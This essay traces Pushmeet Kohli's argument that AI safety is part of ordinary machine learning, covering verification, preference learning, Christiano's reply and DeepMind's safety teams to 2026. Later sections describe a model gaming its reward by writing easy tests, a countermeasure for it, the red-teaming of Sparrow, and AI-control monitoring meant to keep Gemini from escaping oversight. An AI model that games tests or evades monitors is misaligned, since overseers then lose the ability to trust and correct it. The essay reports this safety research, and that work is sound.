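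A full specification for recognizing cars would require the network to classify every picture of a car, and no other picture, as a car, but no one can write down the set of all pictures of cars. Robustness avoids this problem by starting from one labelled photograph and requiring the answer to stay the same for images close to it. A network that calls a scooter a car can also give a stable answer, and only the human label shows that it is wrong.

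In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generative network produces images of the view from a vehicle with another vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and the verifier checks that a second network estimates that distance correctly. The specification is therefore about vehicles on a road, and a proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. But the generator is also a trained network, so the proof applies to real roads only to the extent that the generated images resemble them.

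*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) goes further and says that anyone who could formalise correctness would probably not need a neural network. This is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The power-grid network predicts the solution to a difficult optimisation problem, but the laws and limits a solution must obey fit in a few equations. For many physical systems, engineers can also state requirements exactly even though they can't specify the whole task.

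"Be honest" is much harder to specify. Honesty means asserting only what one believes, so an exact specification would have to define which internal states of a network count as beliefs and which texts assert them. A specification that required true statements instead would need a list of all truths, and would count an honest mistake as a violation. The chatbot filter in VNN-COMP comes closest. One of its two versions recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. A proof shows that the filter recognises every point in a box around the paraphrases that researchers generated. The proof doesn't cover the separate model that turns sentences into numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

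### Specifying outcomes instead of outputs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that the specification describe effects on the world instead of the network's outputs. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue the idea.

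This answers part of Kohli's objection. Engineers can specify an outcome, such as "keep the voltage within these limits", without describing how the controller should choose its actions. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model of the world guarantees nothing about the world itself, and that no one has sufficiently complete models of things like human biology. Dickson's objection is strongest for general assistants, because their world model would have to include the people who act on their advice, and weakest for power grids and aircraft, where engineers already rely on tested models.

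Since 2024, AI has also made proofs much easier to produce. AlphaProof, from the science unit that Kohli went on to lead, was an early system that wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, but they do have to read the theorem. Lean can confirm that $y$ stays positive when the inputs move by up to 0.05, but whoever writes the specification has to determine whether the sensors in a real machine drift by 0.05 or by 0.2. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes a larger share of the work, which makes Kohli's point more pressing.

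### Preferences and written principles

Developers of language models mostly state what they want in two ways, and neither involves an equation for good behaviour. The first is to collect comparisons. People see two answers, $A$ and $B$, and pick the better one, and a second network learns a score $r$ that predicts their choices, typically through

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

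Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The second way is to write principles in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI in its Model Spec. People or other models judge answers against the text, and developers use those judgements in training.

DeepMind combined the two in 2022 in Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 rules, including one against pretending to be human. Participants compared its answers and tried to trick it into breaking the rules, and the tricks succeeded 8% of the time. That percentage is a test result and depends on how hard the participants tried.

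A proof would need an exact condition. One could require the learned score to exceed some threshold for every possible prompt, which is in principle precise enough for a verifier. But the score comes from a network that makes errors, so the proof would only show that the model scores well according to that network. If the network gives a high score to a confident falsehood, a model can state the falsehood and still meet the specification. Written principles have the same problem, because someone has to judge whether a particular answer was honest, and there is no formula for that.

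The fourth direction in the 2019 post, learning specifications from people's feedback, has thus become ordinary practice, and far more people use models trained this way than use any system with a formal proof. But it has not produced the written specifications that a verifier needs. Developers correct their models one case at a time, much as Kohli's speaker tells the listener that a scooter is not a car without defining "car".

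## Whether safety is a separate task, and how the company organised it

Kohli argued in 2019 that safety work also benefits the organisation that does it. He told Wiblin that many people see safety as a tax, an extra burden that developers accept in order to do things correctly. Training a chatbot on human feedback is an example of safety work with this added benefit. It makes the chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, and it also makes the chatbot follow instructions well enough to sell.

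### Kohli's argument

In Wiblin and Harris's transcript, Kohli started from his picture of machine learning as a translation service. On that view, a system that departs from its specification is a bad translation, whatever else it can do. Robustness is then part of machine learning's ordinary aim of generalisation, which means behaving as intended on inputs that were not in the training data. Wiblin asked what people should do if they couldn't get one of the few safety jobs. Kohli replied that machine learning and the robustness problem "are not different from each other", and that everyone in the field should be asking whether their system is robust.

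He also thought that keeping a classifier consistent with its specification and keeping a very capable system aligned with human values were, at a basic level, versions of the same problem. If so, work on today's systems also prepares for much more powerful ones.

His own comparison was a drive around the world. Over one kilometre, a seat belt hardly matters, but the driver who reaches the end of the whole route will probably be one who wore it. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that an unbelted driver has a 1 in 20,000 chance per kilometre of dying in a crash, and that a belt halves it. Over 40,000 km, the chances of finishing are

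$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000}\approx 14\%\ \text{without a belt},\qquad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000}\approx 37\%\ \text{with one}.$$

The seat belt comparison works partly because drivers who skip the belt risk their own lives. When a company skips a safety measure, much of the harm may fall on users or strangers, so a measure can be worth having even if it isn't worth the money to the company.

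Wiblin offered a second comparison, which he had heard from someone else. He said nobody employs bridge builders and, separately, specialists who keep bridges from falling down, because a bridge that falls down isn't a bridge, and Kohli agreed. The episode's introduction adds that Stuart Russell, co-author of the most popular AI textbook, had suggested that the term "AI safety research" might have to be dropped if this view is right. The comparison fits design better than checking, because bridge designers do plan for storms, but in many countries an engineer who had no part in the design must also check it.

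When Wiblin asked whether some capabilities research should wait for safety work to catch up, Kohli said it depended on the context. He thought developers ought to understand a system before using it where failures are dangerous, but that an experiment or a proof of concept could go ahead.

He also granted that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could in principle solve any problem) would raise a separate problem. A system built for one domain needs only a limited language for its instructions, but nobody knew which language would suffice for a system that could be asked for anything and might have its own concepts. People would have to build a translator between the system's concepts and their own, or build the system to share theirs. Ordinary language has since become the usual way to instruct AI systems, which removes much of the practical difficulty.

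### Paul Christiano's answer

Later in 2019, Wiblin put Kohli's view to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger 2019) reproduces the exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Christiano agreed that making a system do what people want is closely linked to making it more capable. But he distinguished work that changes when powerful AI arrives from work that changes how things turn out. He argued that if all AI work grew by the same proportion, everything would happen sooner and little else would change, so the average AI job is "roughly a wash", even when it improves a product. He thought people who want to affect the outcome should work on problems that companies could leave unsolved and still make money.

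By this standard, the problem that Kohli had singled out as special to AGI was one of the less worrying ones, because companies have to get their systems to understand instructions in order to sell them. Christiano was more concerned about a system that understands very well what people want but isn't trying to help them get it, which a shared language would not fix.

Kohli could answer that such a system still violates its specification, so the right response is to search for its worst behaviour before anyone relies on it. Christiano would have accepted this. He was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, adversarial training and verification, because ordinary training can't rule out a catastrophic failure in a situation that never came up in training. He added that an adversary won't think of everything, and saw verification as one way to address that. His disagreement with Kohli was about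 the ordinary machine learning job and had little to do with the work of Kohli's group. Christiano was also less optimistic than Kohli sounded, and put the chance of losing most of the future's value in the tens of percent.

The most useful defence of Kohli in the comments came from John_Maxwell, who thought that safety probably depends on details. He said that computer security had no grand theory, and that widely used encryption relied on the unproven difficulty of factoring large numbers. He therefore thought it could be valuable to have safety-minded people at the cutting edge, where they would learn how the algorithms might go wrong. Christiano had similarly said that he would accept a field twice the size if half its members cared about the long term, even though this would leave less time to work on alignment. Bensinger, whose views were closer to Christiano's, would have considered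 a general speed-up of AI bad news.

A discussion under the Alignment Newsletter's review raised a problem with the idea of translation. In program synthesis, a computer writes a program to meet a specification. A student who wants a sorting function may ask only that each item in the result be smaller than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so a program can be a perfect translation of the specification and still be useless. This mistake does little harm, because anyone who runs the program will notice it. The argument that safety pays for itself is weaker when a faulty specification produces something that sells well and fails much later.

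### What safety work costs

Robust image classifiers are less accurate than undefended ones on unaltered pictures. A buyer who expects attacks can reasonably reply that the undefended model is worse at the full task, which includes altered pictures. For other buyers, "tax" is a fair word for the lost accuracy.

Language models have given Kohli's view more support. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) gives a second DeepMind researcher's account of the question. Shah had reviewed Kohli's episode for the newsletter and was by then on the technical AGI safety team. He said that the company already had the capabilities for many useful products, and that the bottleneck was getting models to do good things and not bad ones. He added that colleagues were taking more interest in the people who worked on that.

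In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, by then head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said more about the trade-offs involved in safety work. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed and command of many languages, and a change that makes the model safer can damage something unrelated. Sometimes his team adds a promising data set to the later stages of training, finds that the model has become worse at another task, and has to drop the data. Shah thought the company did care about safety, but because it can make only a few such changes at a time, he advised outsiders to treat it as apathetic. He also gave DeepMind credit for having funded an AGI safety team for years when it "didn't need to", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is essential to a developer's work.

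It can be hard to say whether a measure is a tax, as one of his team's own methods shows. A model that has to write tests and then code that passes them could cheat by writing easy tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing code also reinforces the earlier step of writing the tests, so the model can learn to cheat. The team's alternative, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each step only for how promising it looks to an overseer at the time. Writing easy tests then earns no reward when the code later passes, and the method works even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick.

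But the model also loses any reward for a brilliant step that the overseer doesn't understand, so a Go program trained this way might never surpass its teachers. Shah still guessed that the method would improve models overall at present levels of capability, because feedback on each step gives a model more information than one score at the end. The method would also need much more human input. His team's paper showed that the method can prevent the cheating, but did not test his guess about performance.

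### The two teams after 2019

At the time of Kohli's interview, DeepMind had two "sister teams" for technical safety. His group worked on problems in existing systems, while the technical AGI safety team worked on very hard problems that he expected to arise within a few years. He said the teams worked closely together and shared techniques.

The Robust and Verified group still had that name in 2021, when the abstract for *Neural Network Verification*, a talk hosted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, credited several of the group's members with joint work on faster and tighter proofs. Kohli's science unit, AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives, now covers fields from biology and fusion to software and cybersecurity. His Google staff page lists the unit's systems as including AlphaProof, SynthID and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

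SynthID, Google's watermarking system, is the closest of these to the 2019 program. It puts a hidden mark in AI-generated material so that a detector can recognise it later. The mark has to survive ordinary editing and, ideally, deliberate attempts to remove it, which is a robustness problem. The designers can also specify much of the requirement exactly, by requiring the detector to find the mark after any edit in a given set.

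Some of the same researchers also worked on medicine, according to the publications listed on Kohli's page. Dvijotham, a co-author of the 2019 post, was first author of a 2023 paper on when a hospital should trust an AI diagnosis. Dathathri, who led the 2020 work on semidefinite programming, joined a project on writing reports for chest X-rays.

Dvijotham and his colleagues took a diagnostic model that makes mistakes and trained a second system to decide, for each image, whether to accept the model's answer or leave the case to a clinician. On data from a large British breast-screening programme, the combination found as many cancers as the usual two human readers, with 25% fewer false alarms and 66% fewer images for clinicians to read. The diagnostic model did much worse on a new population, but after training on only 40 cases from that population, the second system could outperform both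 the model alone and the clinicians alone.

This is a strong example for Kohli because a safety measure, knowing when not to trust the model, made the product more accurate and saved work. It worked partly because screening programmes already count missed cancers and false alarms, and a clinician was available to take over. A company selling a general chatbot has neither advantage for most questions people ask.

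### How the technical AGI safety team works

In response to listeners' questions, Shah described his team's role as advisory. It can't veto the training or release of a dangerous system. If he thinks something is wrong, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who began as head of safety and now also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend to her superiors that Google not launch the model, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them all.

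Shah disliked the question's assumption that safety staff and the company are opponents. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information. He needs fewer people with new research ideas than he used to, and more who can get an obvious improvement into the product without breaking anything. This is close to Wiblin's bridge analogy, with safety people working among the builders. It also leaves safety staff dependent on managers who have a launch date to meet.

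In 2025, about 30 Google DeepMind staff published a plan called *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which they accepted that AGI could arrive by 2030. Shah explained that the plan's main assumption is that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, even if that happens over a short time. The team can therefore prepare for problems between three months and five years ahead, rather than try to solve every problem of superintelligence now. If the company found it was unprepared, it might slow down, pause development or talk to governments.

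The assumption is that each generation of models will be similar enough to the next for people to learn from it, which is a more careful version of Kohli's belief that near-term and long-term problems are alike. But Shah took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models. He had become worried about misalignment because people might be unable to follow the reasoning of systems more capable than themselves, and current systems don't yet pose that difficulty. At some point, a safety method also has to keep working as AI becomes strong enough to take over.

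He isn't counting on formal proof that a model will behave well, and in 2023 he said he didn't expect a clear technique with a "proof-level guarantee". For the next few years, he expects the argument that Gemini won't escape human control to rest largely on AI control, which assumes that the model may be hostile and limits what it could do. This approach owes much to the nonprofit Redwood Research.

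Google would treat an AI agent working inside the company like an employee it doesn't trust. The agent would have its own identity, with far fewer permissions than the person it works for, and would have to justify each request for more. A monitor would read the agent's written reasoning and refer suspicious cases to people. Some of this relies on exact specifications again, this time for what an agent may access. Engineers can state precisely which files an agent may open, and ordinary software can enforce the rule, whereas nobody can write down what it means for Gemini to be trustworthy.

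### Moving safety staff towards the models, and away

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that this would bring the teams closer to where it builds and scales its models. It had recently moved other responsibility staff to its central Trust and Safety team, where it was spending more on testing. The move into Google DeepMind closely follows Kohli's reasoning, since if safety is part of building a good system, the people responsible for it should work alongside the builders.

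The leadership changed two years later. Kohli had said in 2019 that DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, were very clear about the need to deploy AI safely, and that his first work there grew out of this. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported Hassabis's departure as CEO on 5 August 2026. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes his new role as that of a strategic chairman and says Google is concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would keep advising the laboratory's leaders from London and work with Pichai on AGI strategy.

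Demis Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's main concern would be the plan for Gemini, and he called for "absolute intention and velocity". These statements don't establish a change in safety policy, but his appointment puts the laboratory under someone whose stated priority is delivering the product, and Shah had already described how launch schedules put pressure on evaluators to finish quickly.

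Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email about the responsibility team. According to the summary of her report in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Google was moving the team of about 90 out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles its lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the change to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. The reported move did not include Shah's team, which also evaluates models for dangerous capabilities.

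Staff told managers that they would be less independent and would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. According to DIGITIMES, they also feared that they would become worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. This fear follows directly from Google's explanation in 2024, because if being close to the models helps responsibility staff do their work, moving them away makes that work harder.

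A tester who doesn't report to the people launching Gemini may find it easier to ask for another month. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because its staff make Google's case to governments and a worrying test makes that harder. Shah would like outside auditors to do more of the checking, with enough access to learn the details and without the biases of people inside a company. He agreed with Wiblin that the way central banks supervise commercial banks was almost exactly the model he wanted. If the staff's fears are justified, the responsibility team will have less access than it had in Google DeepMind, without gaining an outside auditor's independence.
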